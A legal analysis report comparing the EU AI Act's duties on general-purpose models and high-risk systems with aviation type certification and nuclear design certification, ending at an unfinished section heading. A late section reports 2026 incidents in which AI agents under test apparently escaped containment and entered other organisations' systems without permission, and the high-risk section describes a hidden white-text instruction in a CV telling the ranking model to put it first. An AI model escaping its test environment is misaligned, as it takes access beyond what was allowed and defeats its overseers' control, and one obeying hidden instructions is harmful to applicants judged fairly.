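# Model-level and system-level duties in AI law, compared with certifying a design and licensing its operation

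## Models, systems, and the difference between approving a design and permitting its operation

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in 2026, sets separate duties for AI models and AI systems. Suppliers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different products, have one set of duties. Those who build or use AI systems for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, have another, and their systems may well run on somebody else's model. American proposals and laws divide in a similar way. Some proposals would license the developers of the most capable models, while other bills and state laws regulate what people do with AI.

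Aviation and nuclear power have an older arrangement that looks similar to AI law's split between model-level and system-level duties. A regulator approves the design of an aircraft or a reactor once, and each airline or power company then needs its own permission to operate it. How far AI law does the same is less clear, and depends on what a model is, what a system is, and what each kind of approval does.

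### One recruitment tool and three organisations

Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool uses a language model that a large AI company trained, and the firm pays for access to it through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). When a supermarket chain advertises a job, the tool sends each application to the model, along with the software firm's instructions on how to compare experience with the job's requirements. The firm's own code turns the model's text output into a score, and the chain's recruiter sees a ranked list.

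The model here is the part that the AI company trained. It is not specific to recruitment, and other customers use the same model to correct code or draft letters. The system is the whole working product, which also includes the instructions, the scoring code, the screen and any safeguards. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024), a law firm's guide to the Act, explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A system need not have a single purpose. A general chatbot is also a system, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI system.

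The distinction matters because a bad result can have different causes. Suppose the tool ranks parents returning from leave too low. The model may have learned in training to rate interrupted careers poorly, or the software firm's instructions may penalise gaps in employment. Or the supermarket chain may be using a tool sold for office jobs to hire drivers, with a recruiter who never reads past the tenth name. A test of the model alone could reveal the tendency from training, but it would probably miss the instructions and would certainly miss the recruiter's habits.

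The Act assigns roles based on what each organisation does. A provider develops a model or a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. So the AI company is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system. The software firm is also a downstream provider because it builds a model into its product. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the tool under its own authority. One company can hold several roles. If the AI company built a recruitment tool on its own model and used it to hire its own staff, it would be the provider of both the model and the tool, and also the deployer.

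Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) recount in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that lawmakers first wrote the Act around AI systems, with the system's provider as the main accountable party. They added a parallel regime for general-purpose models when products such as ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, which produced the chain of model provider, system provider and deployer. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft among others, think this chain is too simple, because many products combine several models and services, models build on each other's outputs, and cloud platforms that host large numbers of models have hardly any place in the scheme. The recruitment tool could easily use one company's model to read applications and another's to score them. It still works as an example because the Act's roles stay the same, but more than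 one organisation may hold each role.

In this report, "two-tier" refers to the model tier and the system tier just described. Some commentators use it for a split within the model tier, because the Act requires more of those who supply models with systemic risk (a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models) than of those who supply ordinary ones. The two divisions are independent, so a tool for ranking job applicants can be a high-risk system whether its underlying model is ordinary or carries systemic risk.

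### Certifying an aircraft, and certifying an airline

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The rules are in Part 21 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, cited here from the code's continuously updated online version (eCFR) as of June 2026. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, submits test reports, computations and the type design, which consists of the drawings, specifications, and information on dimensions, materials and processes. To issue the certificate, the FAA must examine the design, complete its tests and inspections, and find that the aircraft meets the airworthiness requirements or that other factors compensate for any unmet requirement and provide an equivalent level of safety. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft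 unsafe for the category in which the applicant wants it certified.

If a design has a feature that nobody foresaw when writing the standards, the FAA prescribes special conditions, which are safety standards for that product alone, and the applicant has to meet those as well. A novel design still has to go through the process, but the regulator must know enough to write the missing standard.

A type certificate approves an aircraft design, not any particular aircraft. The FAA also issues an airworthiness approval for each aircraft that leaves the factory, certifying that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

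The designer also has duties after delivery. Section 21.50 of Part 21 requires the holder of a design approval to give the owner Instructions for Continued Airworthiness, which explain how to inspect and maintain the aircraft, and to make them available to others who must comply with them. The Airworthiness Limitations section of those instructions is part of the type design, so the approved design can include inspection intervals as well as physical dimensions such as the thickness of a spar. The holder must also report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. The list in the eCFR text includes engine failures and toxic gases in the cabin, but excludes failures that the holder determines were caused by improper maintenance or use.

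The link between designer and operator is even closer for twin-engined aircraft on long routes far from any diversion airport, because the designer is responsible for an engine shutdown rate that depends partly on how airlines run their aircraft. The holders of the aircraft's and the engine's type certificates report monthly on the reliability of the world fleet, and must issue service information to airlines to keep in-flight engine shutdowns at or below a set rate. That rate is generally 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours for aircraft approved to fly more than 180 minutes from a diversion airport.

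Running an airline requires separate permission. Part 119 of the same title requires an air carrier to hold its own certificate and operations specifications, a document in which the FAA sets out the kinds of operation it has authorised for that company and the limits on them. Part 121, which covers scheduled airlines flying larger aircraft, governs how the airline trains its crews, dispatches its flights and maintains its fleet. The airline has to show that it can keep the aircraft in the condition the FAA approved and fly it within its limits, but it does not have to prove again that the wing is strong enough.

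### Certifying a reactor, and licensing a plant

US nuclear law makes the same distinction and is more explicit about what the design approval settles. Under Part 52 of title 10, a reactor vendor can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a standard design certification without a customer or site. The July 2026 text in eCFR's *Standard Design Certifications* requires the application to contain enough information for the Commission "to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design".

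That standard is demanding for a reactor with no particular site, so the vendor postulates site parameters and analyses the design against them. In one test, the vendor assumes a release of radioactive material from the core and uses the containment's expected leak rate and the postulated weather to calculate whether a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area would receive more than 25 rem of radiation during any two-hour period after the release begins. The certification does not cover parts that depend on the actual site, such as the cooling-water intake, but the vendor must state the interface requirements those parts will have to meet. If the Commission is satisfied, it issues the certification as a rule after public comment, and the rule lasts 40 years.

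A company that wants to build and run a plant then applies for a combined licence, which covers construction and, subject to conditions, operation. Under eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, a company whose application refers to a certified design can incorporate the vendor's safety analysis instead of producing its own. It must show that its site falls within the parameters in the certification and that the plant meets the interface requirements. Much of the rest of the application concerns the company itself, including its technical and financial qualifications, lines of responsibility, training of reactor operators, and plans for emergencies and security.

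A rule of finality links the two approvals. In deciding on the licence, the Commission "shall treat as resolved" the matters it resolved when it certified the design. An opponent of a plant can argue that the site is wrong or the company unfit, but generally cannot reargue the certified containment. The rule also binds the Commission. According to the eCFR text, it may order a change to an approved part of one plant's design only if two conditions hold. The change must be necessary for adequate protection of the public or for compliance with the regulations that applied at certification, and there must be special circumstances, which the Commission has to weigh against the loss of standardisation. If the Commission finds a flaw in the design itself, it can amend the certification through a new rulemaking, and the amendment then applies to practically every plant that uses the design.

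The licensee uses a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria to check that the plant has been built as designed. The certification contains the list for the certified part of the design, and the NRC must ensure that the licensee carries out the checks. At least 180 days before the plant is due to load fuel, the Commission publishes a notice, and people whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days to ask for a hearing. The hearing is about whether the plant as built meets the acceptance criteria. Anyone asking for one must make an initial showing that the plant does not or will not meet them, and that safety would suffer as a result.

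This path has been little used. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* reports that only two reactors started operating in nearly 40 years under the process that preceded Part 53, a new and separate licensing route. Part 52 is also under revision. On 1 July 2026 the NRC issued a 553-page proposal that covers Part 52 and seven other parts of the code, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* notes that the proposal would stop the Commission from changing a certification merely to increase standardisation, which is currently one of seven grounds for a change. The nuclear rules are useful for comparison because they spell out the logic of approving a design and its operation separately, but aviation is better evidence that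 this logic works at scale.

### Six questions

Many safety laws involve tests, documents and a regulator but do not work this way. Six questions help to tell whether a given law does.

1. Does the law require approval beforehand? Both regimes make people wait, though not at every step. Under the eCFR text a licensee may go on building a reactor "at its own risk" before the NRC has found any of the acceptance criteria met. It may not run the reactor. A duty to file documents, or to report accidents later, leaves a company free to start.

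2. Does the approval cover a defined range of conditions? A certified reactor has its site parameters, and an aircraft has the operating limitations in its flight manual. The FAA's restricted category, for work such as crop-spraying and dropping fire retardant, goes further. The aircraft need only be safe under the limitations prescribed for its intended use. Without some such range, an approval would have to hold for anything that anyone might do with the product.

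3. May the operator rely on it? Relying on a regulator's finding is different from reusing the evidence behind one. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, a separate NRC rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects of the US energy and defence departments, but the NRC still makes its own review. With a certified design, the review of the design is over. That has practical value: under hearing rules that The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes, contested licence applications that refer to a certified design can go on a faster track than those that do not.

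4. Does the operator need its own permission? A law could stop at the design and let any buyer use the product as the manual directs. Airlines and power companies have to show that they, as organisations, are fit to operate the thing they have bought.

5. Do design changes need fresh approval? In both regimes it depends on the change. An aircraft needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from the beginning. For lesser changes the FAA may issue a supplemental type certificate, under the statute that OpenJurist reproduces. A nuclear licensee can depart from the plant's design without asking first, subject to a general test for plant changes, so long as it leaves alone the design as the certification rule describes it. It must keep records of every departure.

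6. Can the regulator suspend either approval? The FAA can suspend or revoke type certificates and air carrier certificates alike, under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code. The nuclear regime is lopsided. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to revoke a plant's licence, for instance when the operator breaks its terms, but the Commission can withdraw a design certification only through a rulemaking, with public comment, on one of the listed grounds.

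## Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI by use, which suits general-purpose language models badly. The developer of such a model could fairly say that the model had no high-risk purpose. A software firm that turned it into a recruitment tool would then owe all the duties, while knowing little about how the developer had trained the model or where it tended to fail.

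In its published answers on the model rules, the European Commission first explains that firms building on a model need to understand its capabilities and limitations, partly so that they can meet their own duties under the Act. It adds that companies usually train these models on vast amounts of data that may include copyrighted material, and that some models may present systemic risks. The concern about systemic risk has little to do with helping firms that build on a model. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, it could do so through almost any product that gave access to it, so taking more care over recruitment tools would not prevent the harm.

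Chapter V of the Act sets out the model duties, which apply however the model is later used. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Which models count

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies however the provider supplies the model, but it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, an exception that became important in 2026.

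This definition does not specify how general a model must be, so the European Commission offered a simpler test in July 2025. As a rule, its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text.

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from one of the Act's recitals, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Parameters are the adjustable numbers learned in training. A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose compute because it combines model size and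 the amount of data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it concedes that this is an imperfect proxy for generality. It also changed the threshold after a public consultation. Several of its reference examples had fallen below 10^23 FLOP, but they were research models from universities and non-profit groups, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act should cover.

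The compute threshold can misclassify models in both directions, and the Commission's guidelines allow for that. A model that only transcribes speech or only composes songs is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation.

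The guidelines also address when a model derived from another counts as a separate model. The question arises when a company trains a small model on a large one's outputs, compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware, or merges two models' parameters. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities) as a single model. That model's lifecycle begins when the run begins and continues through release and use. Different considerations apply when another company modifies the model.

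### What every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text current to 27 July 2026, gives all providers of general-purpose models four duties. They must keep technical documentation that describes how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. They must give information to downstream providers, such as the firm that built the recruitment tool. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining. And they must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

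The Act requires providers to publish only one of these documents, the training summary. The technical documentation also covers the model's architecture, computing resources and energy consumption, but the provider keeps it on file until the AI Office asks for it. National authorities can request it through the AI Office. A provider can therefore meet its documentation duty without any official reading the documentation, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to submit its test reports to the FAA.

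The duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a company outside the EU must first appoint a representative inside it. Placing a model on the market includes offering it through an API, offering it as a download, or building it into one's own product. According to the Commission's published answers, using a model in an internal process can also count if that process is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

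Open-source providers need not prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative. To qualify, they must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The reasoning is that a model anyone can inspect already offers much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because published parameters reveal very little about training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

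Until a harmonised European standard exists, Article 53 lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. Following such a standard will give the provider a legal presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

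The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that contain it. The threshold changes as the most advanced models change, and the Commission says in its guidelines that it does not read "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level of capability.

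Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose. The billion-parameter model described earlier would need a hundred billion parameters, with the same data, to reach it.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to the European Commission's answers on designation, the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of users and the model's access to tools. A very capable model trained with little compute could therefore enter the category, as could one with a very large number of users. The Commission may also change the compute threshold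 as technology develops.

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the threshold or it knows that the model will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the guidelines expect them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can therefore learn of a model long before anyone can use it. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company arrived at it, but it need not describe what the model will be able to do.

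Under Article 52, the provider can contest the classification in the same notification but bears the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, to show that the model does not match the most advanced models. The Commission advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the expected use of tools. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear the provider's reply. The duties continue to apply in the meantime.

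A provider whose objection succeeds is free of the extra duties once it learns of the decision, but it must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the objection fails, the provider has owed those duties since the model met the condition, so objecting does not delay them. Under the guidelines, a provider cannot base its objection on the model's safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still presents the risk, and the safeguards count towards the duty to mitigate it.

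When the Commission has designated a model as presenting systemic risk under Annex XIII, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### The extra duties for systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must meet all the duties in Article 53 and four more, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out in full. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the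 AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties last throughout the model's lifecycle. The guidelines call for continuing assessment, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions. In this respect, the duties are closer to those an aircraft manufacturer has after delivery, such as reporting failures and providing maintenance instructions, than to the one-off examination that leads to a type certificate.

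Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which tests are sufficient. The Act leaves those details to the code of practice. Under Article 55 alone, a company could run a reasonable set of evaluations and still not know whether the results allowed it to release the model.

### From framework to model report

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its Safety and Security chapter applies only to those with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed.

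Suppose the AI company behind the recruitment tool has signed the Code and is training a successor that will pass 10^25 FLOP. Under the Code's July 2025 text, the company first writes a safety and security framework describing how it handles risk across its models. The framework covers when during development the company will test, what level of risk it will accept, which safeguards each level requires and who inside the company is responsible. The company should confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and give the AI Office a copy within five business days of confirming it.

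Next the company must identify the model's risks, including four that are always considered: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and then write scenarios that show how each risk could lead to harm. In a scenario for cyber offence, an attacker with modest skills might use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the code to exploit it.

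The company then analyses each risk by reviewing research and past incidents, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests should try to draw out the model's full abilities, since a weak prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. The Code generally calls for independent outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if it cannot find anyone qualified or if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The company also monitors the model after release and uses the results in later analyses.

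The company uses those estimates to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Its framework defines tiers of risk, mostly by capability, and the company checks which tier the model has reached and whether the safeguards suffice. It has to leave a safety margin for errors in the tests and for changes after release. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed as planned, but it can add safeguards and repeat the analysis, limit who gets access, or hold the model back. Safeguards range from filtering the training data to training the model to refuse certain requests. The security measures are meant to prevent theft of the model by employees or outsiders.

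The Code prescribes the procedure in detail but lets each company define its own risk tiers. Two companies could therefore follow the same steps, get the same test results, and make different decisions about whether to release a model. The AI Office can question a company's choice, but in the nuclear regime the regulator sets the limit, so a reactor vendor cannot propose a dose limit of 40 rem in place of 25.

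The model report is the last document before release. In it, the company describes the model and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report also includes the evaluation results, the safeguards in place and any reports from outside evaluators. It resembles a safety case in the nuclear industry, which is a structured argument that a design is safe enough.

After a model is released, the company must report incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines. The company has two days to send a first report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

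### What the AI Office receives before release

A company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office the notification under Article 52, the framework and the model report by the day of release. It may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead with the release.

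A company that has not signed the code of practice must still submit the notification, because the Act itself requires it, and must show by other means that it complies with Article 55. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires it to file a safety report before release.

In either case, the developer can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Act sets no period for the AI Office to review the report and does not require it to make a decision, so a company can file the report and release the model on the same day. The AI Office could in principle object soon after, but it would then be using its enforcement powers against a product already on the market. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must wait for the FAA to make a finding and may not treat silence as consent. The Act's model-level duties therefore do not meet the test of prior approval, even for the most capable models,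 although they require the developer to produce much of the evidence that an approval could be based on.

### Powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had a sequence of formal powers to demand that evidence and act on it. Before then, it relied on discussions with providers, which the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues and still prefers as a first step.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that providers keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The AI Office may open a structured dialogue first. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, the information required and a deadline (summary in European Commission, *Article 91*).

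If a provider's answers are insufficient, or the Scientific Panel raises an alert about systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Office may appoint independent experts from the panel to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

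Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

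A recall comes closest to what the FAA does when it suspends a type certificate. But it is of limited use for an open-source model, because thousands of people may already have copies of the parameters, and the provider cannot get them back.

According to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the same could happen again. The AI Office also has a small staff for judging model reports from the world's largest AI companies. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that the office had nowhere near enough people. AFP put the number at around 125, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put it at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety.

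### The first requests for information

The AI Office used Article 91 within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while a law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August. The first requests cannot have gone out on 29 August, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, is also well placed to know the date.

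It is less clear whether companies had to reply. According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information", but the Mondaq account calls them legally binding. In that account, the distinction between a simple request and one made by formal decision belongs to the rules on AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Under those rules, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. For models, a company can be fined for ignoring a request under Article 91, and Lawfare reads the article the same way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also said, according to Agence Europe, that such requests would become mandatory in August 2026. The title therefore probably did not make a reply optional, though a company that refused to answer could cite it in its defence.

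In one set of requests, the AI Office asked about security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. These companies had not published detailed training summaries and had not joined informal dialogues with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

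The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. On the same day, cash.ch reported that the Commission was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

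Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation into both companies five days later. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarized that article as saying that the AI Office had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Euronews did not report any finding that either company had broken the Act.

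### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

The questions about containment followed several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems without permission. Lawyers doubt that the AI Office can act on these incidents under the Act, because the companies had not yet placed the models on the market.

The objection has a solid basis in the text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development, and said the law was never written with such escapes in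 mind. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, also say the rules do not cover testing, but regard this as a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected.

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier went further, telling AFP that it could enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the internal market. Both accounts require an effect inside the EU, and Euronews noted that the OpenAI incident had affected customers there.

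The Commission can point to parts of the Act that plainly concern development. Article 55 lists development among the sources of risk that a provider must assess, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Under the guidelines, the model's lifecycle starts at pre-training. Starting the duties that early would be strange if a provider could not breach them before release.

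But those provisions can be read more narrowly. A provider is defined as someone who places a model on the market, so the duties may cover the earlier development of a model that the company has released, but not a model that it never releases. The comparison with a virus does not extend the duties to unreleased models, because placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose agent breaks into somebody else's server has not supplied anything. Scannell therefore has the stronger argument about models that are never released.

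The position is different if the agent ran on a new version of a model already on sale. Under the guidelines, everything a provider develops from one pre-training run counts as the same model, before and after release. The company would then struggle to claim that the model had not yet reached the market, although it could still argue that the test itself was exempt. The answer may depend on which pre-training run the agent's model came from, which outsiders usually cannot check but the AI Office can ask about.

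The AI Office can request information without first winning the wider argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and a provider's containment and security methods also bear on its duties for those models. If the Office fined a company for the escape itself, the company could challenge the fine in the Court of Justice. Until the court rules, the Office has a fairly strong claim to information about how companies test their models, but a much weaker claim to punish them for a test that goes wrong.

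## Duties on high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them

The Act's duties on general-purpose models grow with what a model can do, but its duties on high-risk systems, in Chapter III, depend on what a system is for. A small program trained on a few thousand old job applications is high-risk if its provider sells it for ranking applicants, while a chatbot that runs on the world's most capable model is not high-risk if its provider sells it only for planning holidays.

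The provider largely decides what a system is for. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions for use, sales materials and technical documentation. The software firm in the earlier example therefore made its tool high-risk by offering it to employers for ranking applicants. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, points out that a system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, because the provider must assess the intended use before supplying it.

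### Two routes into the category

The first route in Article 6 is for products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives two conditions. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product's own safety law must require a third-party conformity assessment.

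A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. In the European Commission's examples, software that recommends music in a toy is not a safety component, but software that times a lift's doors is, even if its provider only wanted the lift to run efficiently, because a fault could injure a passenger.

Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and trains. Instead, the EU will write corresponding requirements into those products' own safety laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved machinery into this group. Similarly, when the Commission makes civil aviation rules, it must take account of the Act's high-risk requirements without interfering with aviation's existing approval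 procedures.

The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers only particular uses within these areas, not everything that a school or a police force might do with AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives two examples from the Commission's draft guidelines on classification. A system that grades university students is high-risk, but the same system in a language-learning app that leads to no accreditation is not. A system that predicts whether a particular person will become a victim of crime is high-risk, but one that predicts crime at a location is not.

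The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas it already lists. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation, however capable the system is.

Article 6(3) then lets some Annex III systems out of the category. A system escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and if it meets one of four conditions:

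- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns or anomalies in earlier decisions, without displacing the human judgement behind them unless a person properly reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

This filter never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means automatically processing somebody's data to evaluate personal characteristics, such as performance at work. The software firm could probably use the filter for a tool that puts every CV into the same format, but not for one that scores applicants. Selling the scoring tool in several harmless-looking pieces would not help either. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that the draft takes into account whether the pieces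 together shape the outcome.

Providers apply the filter themselves and do not need anyone's prior agreement. A provider must document its reasoning before supplying the system, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

DLA Piper thinks that whether a tool materially influences hiring may depend on how employers use it. That is awkward for the provider, which has to classify the tool before any employer uses it. A tool that only groups CVs by qualification could determine who gets an interview if recruiters read one group and ignore the rest, and the provider might never find out.

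### What a builder has to produce

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for a high-risk system. For the software firm, these are a list of things to build, test and write down. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), part of an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the Act as adopted. The Digital Omnibus has since changed only details of these articles.

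Article 9 requires a risk management system. The firm has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as a low ranking for parents returning from leave, when employers use the tool as intended. It also has to estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse. It should then remove or reduce the risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against those that remain, and tell employers what they need to know. The article does not cover risks that neither design nor information could reasonably reduce.

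The firm must test the tool against metrics and thresholds it has defined beforehand. The Act does not supply any. The firm might decide that its shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women may differ by at most two percentage points, but Article 9 contains nothing to show whether that is the right limit. The remaining risk must be acceptable, and the firm is the first to judge whether it is.

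Article 10 requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. If the firm tested the tool only on applications for office jobs, it would have little evidence about how the tool ranks drivers. The firm must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A new Article 4a lets the firm process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if it cannot find or correct a bias otherwise and deletes the data afterwards. The firm has no comparable records for the underlying language model, so it depends on what the AI company tells it.

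Under Article 11, the firm must write technical documentation before it supplies the tool. The documentation must be detailed enough for an authority or a notified body (an outside organisation designated to assess conformity) to judge whether the tool complies. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically, so that what happened can be traced when a ranking goes wrong.

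Under Article 13, the instructions for use must cover what the tool is for, how accurate it is, when it becomes risky and how the employer should interpret its output. Article 14 requires the tool to be designed so that a person can oversee it. The recruiter must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, override a ranking and stop the tool.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's life. An applicant might use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to the model to rank their CV first, and the firm would have to protect the tool against that. Other articles require a quality management system, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

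### Who checks the system before it goes on sale

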